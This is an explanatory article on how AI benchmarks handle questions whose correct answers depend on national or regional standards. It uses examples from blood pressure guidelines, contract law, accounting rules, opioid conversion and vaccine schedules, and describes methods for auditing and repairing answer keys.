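# Evaluating AI models when the correct answer depends on which country's standards apply

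## Why the same question can have different right answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure how well an AI model does a task. They compare the model's answers with an answer key, and the score is usually the share that match. Most keys list one correct answer per question. This works for questions about the atomic number of iron or the way a drug acts on a cell, but it causes problems when the right answer depends on a rule that holds in one place and not in another. For example, a doctor in Leeds and a doctor in Ohio can each follow their own guidelines exactly and give the same patient different diagnoses.

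A jurisdiction is the country, state or other territory whose rules govern a case. A standard is any rule that decides the right answer, such as a law, a clinical guideline, a subsidy schedule or a professional norm. A question is country-dependent if its correct answer changes with the jurisdiction while the facts stay the same. A paired case is one set of facts with a separate correct answer for each of two or more jurisdictions. A model's default country is the country whose rules it applies, if any, when a question names no country.

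An answer key with one answer per question makes sense only if the same standard applies to everyone who might ask. Benchmark builders seldom argue that it does. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) reviewed medical benchmarks for large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI that answers in text) and found that most multilingual ones are translations that keep the original answers. Two of them, MedExpQA and CasiMedicos, present a medical licensing exam from Spain in four languages and keep the Spanish physicians' answers in all four, without consulting physicians from other countries. The language of a question also doesn't reliably show which country's standards apply. Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in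 Buenos Aires.

### Three examples

Suppose an adult's blood pressure in the clinic is 135/85, meaning 135 millimetres of mercury as the heart beats (systolic) and 85 between beats (diastolic). Does this person have hypertension (high blood pressure)?

A clinic blood pressure reading between 130/80 and 139/89 counts as hypertension under the US guideline but not under the European or English ones. The joint guideline that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology issued in August 2025 keeps stage 1 hypertension at 130–139 systolic or 80–89 diastolic, according to the American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025). The European Society of Cardiology (2024) kept its threshold at 140/90 and now calls readings of 120–139 over 70–89 "elevated" blood pressure. In England, the National Institute for Health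 and Care Excellence (NICE) asks for both a clinic reading of 140/90 or higher and an average of 135/85 or higher from a monitor that the patient wears during the day or uses at home before a doctor confirms the diagnosis.

The English guideline does use that last figure, 135/85, as a threshold, but for readings taken outside the clinic. A question that gives a blood pressure reading without saying where it was taken therefore has no reliable correct answer, even within England.

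| Guideline now in force | Hypertension begins at | A clinic reading of 135/85 is | Usual clinic target on drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHA/ACC, 2025 (American College of Cardiology) | 130 systolic or 80 diastolic | Stage 1 hypertension | Below 130/80 |
| ESC, 2024 (European Society of Cardiology) | 140/90 | Elevated blood pressure | 120–129 systolic |
| England, 2019, last changed February 2026 (NICE) | 140/90 in the clinic, plus 135/85 at home or on a worn monitor | Not hypertension | Below 140/90 under age 80 |

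How much the answers differ between countries depends on the question. *How the Latest Guidelines Are Changing the Diagnostic and Therapeutic Landscape* compares the US and ESC guidelines and shows that both recommend drugs for a patient with diabetes whose blood pressure stays at 135/85 after three months of diet and exercise, even though they give the reading different names. For a patient at low risk of heart disease, the US guideline still recommends drugs after some months of lifestyle change, while the ESC guideline recommends them only from 140/90. If a 60-year-old without other illness already takes blood pressure tablets and has a reading of 135/85, the treatment meets the English target but not the other two. The same reading can therefore raise at least three questions, which are what to call it, whether to start drugs, and whether current treatment is enough. A benchmark builder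 who has checked only the diagnosis in several countries has not checked the answers to the other two.

In a second example, from contract law, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. *CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a legal benchmark that applies several legal systems to the same facts, describes how the outcome varies. In China, the contract's validity may depend on whether the minor's guardian ratifies it. In California, the minor may be able to void it. In Germany, it may require the consent of the minor's legal representative beforehand, or approval afterwards. The teenager therefore appears able to get out of the deal without involving a parent in California, while in China and Germany the outcome depends largely on the adult's decision. As California shows, the standards that apply can be those of a state rather than a country.

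The third example comes from accounting. A shop buys 100 lamps at $10 each, later buys 100 more at $15, and then sells 100 lamps at $20. Revenue is $2,000, but the profit depends on which lamps the accountant treats as sold. Under LIFO ("last in, first out"), the sold lamps are the recent ones, which cost $1,500, so the profit is $500 and the remaining stock is valued at $1,000. Under FIFO ("first in, first out"), the sold lamps are the older ones, which cost $1,000, so the profit is $1,000 and the remaining stock is valued at $1,500. US GAAP, the accounting rules for American companies, allow LIFO. The International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which the European Union and many other jurisdictions require of listed companies, prohibit it. If someone asks whether the shop may use LIFO to report a $500 profit on these sales, the right answer is yes under US GAAP and no under IFRS,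 even though the facts are the same.

Differences between countries are easier to accept in law and accounting, where people expect legislatures and standard-setters to make different choices. They are more puzzling in medicine. Guideline committees in different countries can read the same trials, so one might expect them to give the same advice.

### Why guidelines differ on shared evidence

*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) notes that diagnostic thresholds, approved drug lists and care pathways often vary by country. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, publishes separate US and International editions of some topics. Countries can also use different tools for the same purpose. Bui and colleagues found that the osteoporosis guidelines of the US and the German-speaking countries both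 aim to find patients at high risk of a fracture who need treatment. US doctors combine bone density with a risk calculator of about ten variables, while doctors in Germany, Austria and Switzerland use a tool that includes bone density, sex, age and about fifty other variables.

One reason the right answer can differ between countries is that only some guideline committees consider cost. A committee that must judge whether a drug is worth its price will reject some drugs that work. European guidelines on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder draw on largely the same evidence, but according to *The management of ADHD in children and adolescents*, only the English and Dutch committees considered health economics in making their recommendations.

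Availability is another reason, since no sensible guideline recommends a treatment that pharmacies cannot sell. *Recurrent Urinary Tract Infections in Women* gives the example of MV140, a vaccine taken under the tongue that is widely used in Europe but not approved in North America. Methenamine hippurate, a drug that prevents these infections, is unavailable in Germany. Local disease also matters. According to the same review, the Polish guidance follows the resistance patterns of bacteria in Poland, so a good first antibiotic there could be a poor one elsewhere.

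Committees can also read the trials correctly and still set different targets, because they weigh benefit against harm differently. Lower blood pressure prevents strokes and heart attacks, but aggressive treatment can make a frail person dizzy. According to *The “Lower Is Better” Debate in Hypertension Management*, the ESC allows looser targets for patients who are frail, are aged 85 or over, or feel faint on standing, whereas the US guideline sets a target below 130/80 for the vast majority of patients on drugs.

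Guidelines can also differ because they were published at different times. *Consistency of recommendations for pharmacotherapy of rheumatoid arthritis* puts this first among the reasons why arthritis guidelines disagree, since new evidence may overturn old views between one country's edition and another's.

Publication dates may not fully explain why medical guidelines differ. *Contemporaneous International Asthma Guidelines Present Differing Recommendations* (Gupta, Paolucci and colleagues, 2016) compares the advice on drugs for adults in three 2012 guidelines: one Canadian, one British and one global. All three began with the same reliever inhaler and then added an inhaled steroid, though the British doses were higher. At the third step, the British and global guidelines allowed a single inhaler to serve as both reliever and daily treatment, but the Canadian committee judged the evidence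 insufficient. At the fourth step, the British and global guidelines raised the steroid dose, while the Canadian one added a different drug or switched to the single inhaler.

Gupta and colleagues then checked whether the older literature searches explained the divergence. Mostly they did not, because the great majority of the cited studies came out before the earliest of the three searches ended. Cost and availability also seemed unlikely causes, since the relevant medicines were widely available and none of the committees explicitly considered price. The committees did differ in procedure, with the global one seeking full consensus, the British one unanimity in a small working group, and the Canadian one a majority vote. Gupta and colleagues separate valid reasons for divergence, such as honest disagreement over which studies are relevant, from invalid ones, such as careless appraisal or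 failing to consider outcomes that matter to patients.

Guidelines can differ between countries because of local prices, drug approvals or resistant bacteria, and *European cooperation for clinical practice guidelines in cancer* already called such variation "legitimate" in 2003. They can also differ because of the voting rules their committees used, which don't reflect local conditions. A benchmark question about Canadian practice still has a Canadian answer in that case, because Canadian doctors work under the Canadian guideline however the committee arrived at it. But it is harder to claim that Canadian patients needed a different answer.

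### How often recommendations differ

Few studies measure how much national standards differ, and their figures need careful interpretation. In *A Computational Method for Systematic Comparison of Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Ebben, Swinkels and colleagues (2026) converted the 2022 Dutch and US guidelines for endometrial cancer (cancer of the lining of the womb) into decision trees, which the organisations behind the guidelines approved. Each path down a tree describes one group of patients and ends in a recommendation. The team then compared the recommendations for patient groups that both guidelines define identically.

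They found only 11 such groups. The recommendations were identical in two, related in five, and substantially different in four (36%), although their own results table marks five as different. Some of the differences are slight. For certain early tumours in women under 60, the Dutch guideline advises no further treatment after surgery and the US guideline advises doctors to "consider observation". The table counts these as different, though a patient might not notice the difference. Other differences are large. For two aggressive tumour types, when surgery has left no remaining tumour, the Dutch guideline recommends radiotherapy and considering chemotherapy, while the US guideline recommends observation.

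The small number of matches may matter more to a benchmark than the 36%. The US guideline sorts patients by about 60 characteristics, and the Dutch one by 33. A case written to fit the Dutch guideline may therefore leave out a detail that an American doctor needs in order to answer, and the benchmark's builder would have to add facts before the two countries' answers could disagree.

*Exploring the concordance of recommendations across guidelines on chest imaging* compared 44 recommendations on scans for COVID-19, from 22 guidelines, with reference recommendations on the same clinical question. Eight agreed in both direction and strength, 28 agreed in direction but differed in strength, and eight went in the opposite direction. The share that differed is therefore 82% if differences in strength count, or 18% if only direction counts. The lower figure seems the better guide to how often the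 correct answer to a multiple-choice question would change, particularly as only one of the recommendations stated its strength explicitly.

*Consistency of Recommendations for Evaluation and Management of Hypertension* (Alper, Price and colleagues, 2019) compared eight hypertension guidelines and found "notable inconsistency" that no single source explained. It concluded that individual guidelines are poor proxies for a universally accepted truth. These figures don't show what share of medical exam questions depend on the country, because the studies chose topics with many guidelines, and exams also cover subjects such as anatomy.

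Small differences in written criteria can still change the classification of many patients. Gupta and colleagues cite a review of primary care records that rated patients' asthma by both the Canadian and the global criteria. The two sets gave different results for more than half of the patients whose asthma was "in control" by at least one set.

### Divergence, dispute, outdated practice and error

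Two sources may give different answers because they apply to different jurisdictions, but there are other possible reasons. If both sources are current and each is authoritative in its own country, jurisdiction explains the difference, and specifying the country determines which answer is correct.

Naming a country may not determine the right answer, because bodies within it can set different standards. Britain has two sets of osteoporosis recommendations, and *New horizons in clinical practice guidelines for use with older people* attributes the difference to cost, because NICE applies a cost-effectiveness threshold to drugs while the National Osteoporosis Guideline Group works from efficacy, effectiveness and safety. In the blood pressure example, specifying Europe is not enough either, because the European Society of Hypertension, a separate body from the ESC, has its own categories and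 classes 135/85 as "high–normal". Hospitals also differ. *When Documents Disagree* (2026) compared guidance from transplant centres and classed 20.8% of 68,019 pairs of answers as divergent, though only 0.2% as contradictory. A question in such an area needs to name an institution or have an answer key that accepts more than one answer.

The right answer also depends on how binding the standard is, and a statute leaves less room for departure than a guideline. NICE's *Hypertension in adults* (2019) states that applying its recommendations is not mandatory. An English doctor may have good reasons to treat earlier than it suggests, so "What does NICE recommend?" has a more definite answer than "What should the doctor do?"

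An answer can be outdated even when it follows the right country's standard. The 2017 US guideline made a urine test for kidney damage optional in people with high blood pressure; the 2025 edition recommends it for all of them, according to the American College of Cardiology. A less conspicuous change came in February 2026, when the English guideline added a recommendation to offer healthy-living advice to people with raised blood pressure but no diagnosis of hypertension, according to NICE's *Update information*. An answer key written from the November 2023 edition lacks it. Other answers are errors that no standard anywhere supports. The error may be in the model's answer, in a document, or in the answer key.

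A rule that is wrong for a given question can be foreign, superseded or fabricated. A foreign rule is a real, current rule that someone applies in a jurisdiction where it does not hold, such as the American 130/80 threshold for a patient in Leeds. A superseded rule once held in the right jurisdiction but has been replaced, such as the optional urine test in Ohio. A fabricated rule does not hold in any jurisdiction. All three can reach a model through its context, meaning any text that comes with the question, such as a retrieved guideline, a clinic's protocol or a user's claim.

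A rule's label depends on the place and date, so it can't be determined from the wording alone. The ESC used to advise bringing a patient's blood pressure below 140/90 before considering a lower target. Its 2024 edition replaced that rule and sends most patients on drugs straight to a systolic pressure of 120–129. But "below 140/90" is the current English target for most adults under 80. An old rule from another country, such as the 2017 American advice on urine tests applied in Leeds, fits neither of the first two definitions exactly, and a builder who finds one should record both its origin and its date.

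Fabrication is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires searching for a source and finding none. A blood pressure threshold of 137/86 looks invented, but one well above today's might only be old. *The Evolution of Blood Pressure Thresholds and Targets over Time* counted 32 national and international guidelines over the last century and found that the professional societies had lowered the threshold for diagnosis as evidence came in. Before calling a strange number fabricated, a checker has to search other countries' rules and earlier editions of the home country's.

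## Finding country-dependent questions in an existing benchmark

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Bang, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and found that those testing knowledge come mostly from professional licensing exams, including exams from the US, China, Spain and South Korea. A candidate in Seoul knows that a question is about Korean practice, so the examiners don't need to say so. When the question is reused in a benchmark, its text may not show which country it is about. Models also seldom get credit for pointing out that this information is missing. Bang found only three knowledge benchmarks with questions to which "insufficient information" is a valid answer.

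Someone who wants to reuse such a benchmark can audit it in four steps:

1. Flag the questions whose answers might depend on the country.
2. Ask experts from several countries to answer them independently.
3. Trace each disagreement to the rule behind it.
4. Add a country to the question, accept several answers, or drop the question.

Researchers have tried parts of this procedure, often while looking for something else.

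### How many questions to expect

Zhang and Choi (2021) made an early count in *SituatedQA*, using general-knowledge questions rather than exams. They found that about 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a widely used set, had answers that depended on when or where someone asked them. Questions that depended on place were scarce, partly because earlier annotators had often rejected them when they couldn't agree which place a question was about. To get more, Zhang and Choi took questions that named a place and deleted the name. One resulting question, "When was the last time states were created?", has the answer 1996 for Nigeria and 1959 for the United States.

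*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) examined MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects that researchers often translate to test models in other languages. At least three annotators read each of 2,850 sampled questions and noted whether it required cultural, geographical or dialect knowledge. By majority vote, 28% of the questions did. Of those that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. The annotators thought only 2.4% of the sampled questions had answers that change over time.

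The 28% could be too high or too low as an estimate of how many questions are country-dependent, because the tags don't measure that. A question about American history requires knowledge of the US, but its answer is the same in every country. The annotators tagged all the sampled Moral Scenarios questions, although the instruction in those questions already specifies "moral standards in the US". They tagged none of the Clinical Knowledge questions and only 19 of 350 medical questions overall. Their instructions described culture as customs, values and beliefs, and geography as landmarks and environmental features. A national threshold for high blood pressure fits neither description, so a builder who removed every tagged question could still be left with the 135/85 problem.

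Model rankings shifted more on the tagged questions, with an average of 5.7 rank changes per language, compared with 3.4 on the others. Singh and colleagues recommended reporting results for the two groups separately. Some later projects have rewritten the questions and answers for a particular country.

### Why translation doesn't help

An exam translated into Japanese still has answers based on the original country's guidelines, drug approvals and health services. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, using HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written criteria for a good reply. They had one language model translate the conversations and another judge whether the material suited Japan. The second model judged about 82% of the conversations suitable without changes, but only 39% of the criteria.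 For example, people in many countries ask what to eat after a diabetes diagnosis, but one Japanese reply that suggested tofu and natto failed a criterion partly because it left out foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt.

The 61% figure for unsuitable criteria is probably too high. No clinician checked the classifications, and the counts for criteria add up to exactly 5,000, the number of conversations. The model therefore seems to have given one label to each conversation's whole list of criteria. If so, it could have labeled an entire list as needing changes because of a single American phone number.

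A smaller project with physicians gives a better idea of the problem. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), Japanese doctors adapted 79 HealthBench conversations, with 1,022 criteria, to Japanese practice. About a third of the criteria (335) needed changes specific to Japan. The team had chosen conversations with patients and deliberately included some that seemed to need major edits, so this share may not hold for all of HealthBench.

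One conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, is about acute chest pain. The translated criterion still required Brazil's emergency numbers, but Japan's ambulance number is 119. Eighteen models answered three times each, and none of the 54 replies met the translated criterion. Forty-eight met the Japanese version, and the other six advised calling an ambulance or going to an emergency department without giving the number. The translated benchmark therefore marked good advice as a failure in nearly every case.

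Overall scores can hide such mistakes. For conversations whose text hadn't changed, the team graded the same replies under both sets of criteria. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded criteria and 25.5% of the criteria adapted specifically to Japan, compared with 7.3% when the team regraded identical criteria. But the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models stayed in largely the same order. A translated benchmark may thus be good enough for choosing the best of several models but a poor guide to whether a model's advice is right for patients in Japan.

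### Flagging candidates

The easiest way to look for country-dependent questions is to search for the names of countries, agencies and guidelines, but this gives false alarms, as an example from law shows. For *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Jurisdictional Variations?* (2025), Kanwal, Robaldo and colleagues searched six UK Acts for mentions of England, Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, and collected 245 sections.

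A section of a law often names a territory even though the rule doesn't differ between countries. Section 127 of the Education Act 2005 states "This section extends to England and Wales", which defines where the section applies without indicating any difference between the two. Section 114 defines "regulations" separately for England and for Wales, but only to identify who makes them. But section 47 gives "denominational education" a different meaning in each country, so a question about that term could have two right answers. In the Social Housing (Regulation) Act 2023, five sections name a territory, and none contains a real difference.

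A language model can remove many of these false alarms. Kanwal and colleagues had GPT-4o separate real differences from mere mentions, and a manual check found that it had put 79 of 80 sections in the right group. For one Act, however, GPT-4o omitted 15 of the 35 sections from its output, and it still omitted three on a second run. An auditor who uses a model this way should at least check that the output has as many items as the input.

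Keyword search also misses questions, which is worse for a benchmark because questions that name no country are the most likely to need one specified. Zhang and Choi trained a small language model to recognise questions that depend on place. It found 85% of them, though about 30% of its flags were wrong. People doing the same task on a sample of 50 questions found 89%, with 27% of their flags wrong. These were general-knowledge questions, and a current model that can search national guidelines might do better on medical ones. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because experts will check each flag later.

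Models' answers can also help identify suspect questions. *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions, then sent experts the 20 that the fewest models answered correctly, along with 20 that every model got right. If nearly all models disagree with the answer key, the question may be hard, the key may be wrong, or another answer may be defensible.

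This method will tend to miss country-dependent questions with American answers. If most models assume US rules, they will agree with a US answer key, and the question will look sound. Zhang and Choi saw a tendency to assume the US in models from 2021. When a question named no place, a system that looked up its answers in Wikipedia gave the correct answer for the United States 23.8% of the time, for India 10% of the time, and for other common locations 5.9% of the time.

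An audit should therefore include a random sample of unflagged questions. In the 2026 Japanese project, specialists reviewed every conversation they were given, including those that seemed to need little editing. Two other physicians then checked the result and objected more often to the criteria that had seemed to need no work. They objected to 14.1% of the criteria that the specialists had left as translated, but to only 5% of those where the specialists had adopted a language model's proposed version.

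### Getting independent answers

The experts should answer each question without seeing the answer key, and they should practise in the country they answer for. *WorldBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks set in particular places, used 40 annotators for each of its eight combinations of language and country, all born and living in that country. They checked whether each task was realistic there, and the final benchmark has 1,600 of the 1,840 to 2,080 candidate tasks. Living in the country isn't enough for a medical or legal benchmark, because few patients know which edition of a guideline their doctor follows.

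An audit needs at least two experts from each country. If one German and one American doctor disagree, the cause may be their countries' guidelines, but two German doctors might have disagreed as well. In the Japanese project, pairs of physicians in the same country judged whether a model's reply met the same written criterion, and they agreed on only 75.6% of 911 judgments. An auditor who consulted one expert per country could easily mistake this kind of disagreement for a national difference.

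It also helps to ask each expert not only for an answer but also for the document they relied on, its edition, and any fact they needed that the question didn't supply. A case written for one country may omit a detail that doctors elsewhere use, as with the Dutch and US cancer guidelines.

### Tracing disagreements: the methadone example

An audit of MedCalc-Bench shows how hard it can be to tell a wrong answer from one that follows a different rule. The benchmark tests whether models can calculate 55 medical scores from patient notes. To produce the reference answers, its builders had GPT-4 extract the facts from each note and then used scripts to calculate the scores. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited all 1,047 test questions in three phases.

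In the first phase, another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked each answer and its working five times, with access to web search. The team flagged the 279 answers (26.6%) in which at least four of the five checks found a problem. In the second phase, Gemini saw only the note and the question and calculated the answer five times. Its results agreed well enough to give a new answer for 887 questions. Of these answers, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 cases Gemini concluded that the score couldn't be calculated from the note. In total, the audit changed 286 answers, or 27.3% of the test set.

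In the third phase, three physicians at Stanford recalculated 50 of the disputed answers, one physician per question, without seeing the old or new answer. They agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10. The team had picked these 50 from the largest disagreements, so the result doesn't mean that only a fifth of the original answers were right.

Many of the errors had nothing to do with jurisdiction. In one case GPT-4 had recorded a patient's haemoglobin as albumin, a different blood protein, which gave an impossible value. The physicians' comments also showed that some questions had no single right answer. Some notes covered weeks of illness with no indication of which day the score was for, and naming a country wouldn't fix those questions. For other questions, the scoring rule varied with time and place.

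Methadone is the clearest example. Doctors compare opioid drugs by converting each dose into the amount of morphine that would have a similar effect, measured in morphine milligram equivalents. Suppose a patient takes 70 mg of methadone a day. Older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a multiplier of 12 for doses above 60 mg, so the answer is 70 × 12 = 840. The CDC's current guideline uses 4.7, which gives 70 × 4.7 = 329. MedCalc-Bench accepts numbers within 5% of its recorded answer, so a model using one rule will fail if the answer key uses the other.

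The answer 840 is out of date under the federal guideline but may still be correct under some states' guidance. Ye and colleagues cite 2025 documents from Maryland and Utah as evidence that some states' guidance still reflects the older schedule. An auditor who sees only a superseded rule might replace 840 with 329 and miss this difference. The CDC also warns that the conversion becomes unreliable at higher doses, so a careful doctor might not rely on either number.

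The automated phases of this audit were poorly suited to finding such cases. In the second phase, Gemini's instructions were to look up the "current, generally accepted" formula. Five runs would probably all choose 4.7, and the audit would then count 840 as an error. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a majority vote can't remove a bias common to all the runs, which share a model and a prompt. The physicians also all worked at one university in California, and a pharmacist in Maryland might have raised the problem sooner.

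### Deciding what to do with each question

Once the auditor has traced a disagreement, the decision is usually straightforward.

| What the sources show | What to do |
|---|---|
| Each jurisdiction has one clear, current rule | Name the jurisdiction and date in the question |
| Current authorities in one jurisdiction disagree | Name the authority, or accept each answer that has a source |
| The answer key follows a superseded rule | Correct the key and record the new edition |
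| The question leaves out a necessary fact | Add the fact and ask the experts again |
| Nobody can find a rule that supports the key | Drop the question |

The auditor should name the authority in the methadone question, because federal and state guidance can conflict for the same patient. Adding "Using the CDC's 2022 guideline" makes the answer 329, while naming a state schedule that uses the older multiplier makes it 840. Accepting both numbers without changing the question would be easier, but a model could then get full credit for answering 840 for a patient in a state that follows the current CDC guideline.

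Specifying a jurisdiction is easiest when writing the question. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, encouraged its expert writers to hint at the jurisdiction where it mattered. Its questions cover 114 countries and dependencies. One stated aim was to make the scoring criteria less subjective, since experts disagree less once they know which law applies.

Dropping questions is quick. For example, JMMLU, a Japanese version of MMLU, leaves out questions that don't suit Japan. But a benchmark cut down this way tests less and less of what a local professional has to know. It's better to set a question aside for repair, as *BioEVAL* did with the ones its experts sent back for revision.

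Someone should check the edited questions again, because a local name can hide a rule that doesn't suit the country. In the 2026 Japanese project, reviewers found five criteria that still contained foreign assumptions after editing. In one, the editor had replaced a foreign institution with a Japanese one, but the service described didn't exist in Japan. More than a third of the problems that the project corrected during quality control were mistakes in the original HealthBench criteria, such as a penalty for recommending the right first aid. An auditor who labels every disagreement as a national difference would mistake such errors for another country's rules and keep them.

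Finally, the auditor should publish a list of the changes, with the source and date for each, and give the revised benchmark a new version number. MedCalc-Bench's builders began releasing revisions in November 2025, and Ye and colleagues estimate that one of them replaced about 70% of the test questions and answers. Scores from before and after that revision are not comparable, even though the benchmark's name stayed the same.

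## Choosing whose standard supplies the answer

Anyone writing a new benchmark must first decide whose rules will determine the correct answers, whereas an auditor repairing an old one can start from its existing answers.

### When bodies within one country disagree

Suppose a question asks whether a healthy newborn in the United States should get a hepatitis B vaccine. The CDC removed the universal birth dose from its schedule in December 2025. The American Academy of Pediatrics kept its older advice, according to CIDRAP's *States, health organizations reject new CDC vaccine guidance*. In August 2026 the president issued an executive order that shortened the list of vaccines recommended for all children. The order moved hepatitis B, among others, to recommendations based on risk or on a shared decision between doctor and family, according to AJMC's *Trump Childhood Vaccine Order* (2026).

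Whether insurance pays is a separate question. Most American health plans must cover the vaccines recommended by a federal panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). According to Groom's *White House Issues Executive Order on Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), the order didn't change this duty, because it altered neither the panel's recommendations nor the CDC schedule. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* reports that private insurers have also pledged to keep their existing childhood coverage through 2027. A family's paediatrician might therefore recommend a vaccine when the federal government says "it depends", but the family would probably pay nothing for it.

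The easiest way to choose an authority is to ask whose decision the question is about. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a test of Australian rules, takes answers about subsidised medicines from the national subsidy schedule, doctors' bills from the billing schedule, and professional duties from the regulator. This works well because the body behind each source controls the matter being asked about. Nobody controls medical advice in the same way, so a question about it has to name a body, as in "What does the AAP recommend?"

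Some patients fall under several guidelines at once. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) attributes conflicts among guidelines mainly to the number of separate organisations that write them, and finds the problem particularly serious for patients with more than one disease. A question about someone with both heart failure and kidney disease may need to specify which guideline takes priority.

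### Country, state or hospital

By 20 January 2026, 28 states (counting Washington, DC) had announced that they would not follow the new federal advice on at least some childhood vaccines, according to KFF's *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* (2026). By August the number was 30. Most of the states that CIDRAP lists rejected the whole federal schedule, but Alaska and Mississippi departed from it only on the hepatitis B birth dose. Two questions about the same child can therefore require different jurisdictions' standards. In early 2026, a question about hepatitis B in Alaska required the state standard, while one about rotavirus could presumably use the federal standard.

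A benchmark's country labels can hide differences within a country. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) lists provincial bodies from Alberta and British Columbia as sources under "Canada", next to a national task force. If the answer to a question comes from Alberta's cancer guidelines, the question should specify Alberta, unless someone has checked that the other provinces' guidelines agree.

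A good rule is to record, for each question, the largest territory within which the answer stays the same. But a question about one hospital's practice should include the text of the hospital's protocol, because a model can't be expected to know an unpublished protocol.

### Law, guideline or accepted practice

The builder also has to decide what kind of standard the answer key records. Government-approved drug labels seem a convenient source, but in the United States a label legally limits how the manufacturer may market the drug, and courts have held that it isn't the standard of care. In some fields, 30–80% of drug use is for purposes the label doesn't cover, according to *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects what happens to real patients.

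Kaul and Khurshid show how this can produce a wrong answer key. They based a question on a published case in which ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, ended a woman's repeated attacks of pancreatitis (inflammation of the pancreas). They then ran the question through an existing benchmark's automated checks, in which a language model compares the proposed answer with the drug's label. The checks accepted "ineffective" as correct. When the model also had the case report, it chose "effective, with low certainty", but it still chose "ineffective" for an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol. One recovery is weak evidence that a drug works, but it shows that the label alone wasn't enough to answer the question.

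Another option is to ask practising clinicians what they would accept, but their judgments vary. Kaul and Khurshid examined 5,105 HealthBench cases in which two clinicians had each judged whether a model's reply was factually accurate. The two disagreed in 1,258 cases, about a quarter.

Clinicians may also repeat the guideline instead of describing what they do. In HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark, Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of the clinicians' criteria on clinical facts and decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. In large studies of actual care, doctors follow guidelines only about 55–60% of the time. Departures from guidelines include both poor care and sensible adjustments to the patient, so neither figure shows what the answer key should be.

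### Guidelines or patient outcomes

Guidelines are a practical reference because anyone can check an answer against a particular sentence in them, and local doctors are expected to know them. They also contain decisions that cannot be made from trial results alone, such as how much a health service should pay to prevent a fracture.

Kaul and Khurshid object that guidelines are too simple for many patients and too slow to change. They describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen ankles who didn't take her tablets reliably. Her doctor realised that diltiazem was causing the swelling, and that furosemide, given to reduce the swelling, was making her potassium deficiency worse. The doctor stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and the patient improved. OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers from guidelines and similar sources, advised more furosemide and additional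 drugs. The case shows that an answer can follow the guideline and miss what is wrong with the patient, but a single case, published because it ended well, can't show how often guidelines mislead.

They also point out that guidelines don't bind American doctors. Following a guideline may protect a doctor against a malpractice claim, but departing from one isn't in itself malpractice. They would rather test whether models can predict the results of randomised trials. Such tests are rare. Among 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, they found only 16 that focused on treatment, used real outcomes and could be reused as benchmarks. They answer the objection that any usable medical AI must conform to guidelines by arguing that AI should help resolve medical controversies and improve on the status quo.

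That is a reasonable goal for research, but it doesn't remove the need to choose an authority, because someone still has to interpret the trials. *ARCagent* (2026), a system for answering clinical questions, uses a dispute over ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome) as a test case. England's NICE and Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care take opposing positions on graded exercise as a treatment, and they reached different conclusions about cognitive behavioural therapy from the same trial data.

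A guideline that lags behind the evidence is a harder test for both approaches. After drugs and radiation, some rectal cancers can no longer be detected on examination. The patient can then have surgery or be closely monitored, which doctors call "watch and wait". In a 2021 guideline, the Spanish Society of Medical Oncology and partner groups said they could not formally recommend watch and wait, and reserved it for trials and individually selected patients. The 2025 edition says that its cancer outcomes are comparable to those of surgery and that doctors should present it as an option.

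If a question were about such a patient in Spain in 2024, an answer key based on the guideline would mark a model wrong for offering watch and wait routinely, though the same advice would be right a year later. A key based on outcomes might mark it correct, but the builder would have to decide when the evidence had become strong enough, which is again a matter of expert opinion. It's better to ask two questions. "What did the Spanish guideline in force in 2024 recommend?" has a fixed answer. "Are cancer outcomes after watch and wait comparable to those after surgery?" has to be answered from the evidence, and the answer shouldn't depend on the country.

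*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) had specialists judge whether a treatment plan conflicted with a guideline. They could answer "no", "yes but justified", or "yes and unjustified". Specialists using this scale could accept watch and wait for a well-chosen patient in 2024 and still penalise a model that had no information about the guideline. But the score then depends on which specialists the builder asks.

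### Local practice with little trial evidence

Traditional medicine is harder still, because there may be no guideline and few trials. By one estimate about 80% of people in Africa rely on herbal medicine for primary care, so a benchmark for African countries can't leave it out. *Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 130 country-remedy pairs, covering over 100 remedies in ten countries. It draws on English-language research from 2020 to 2024 and includes a remedy only if published work reported outcomes and safety comparable to those of an established Western treatment.

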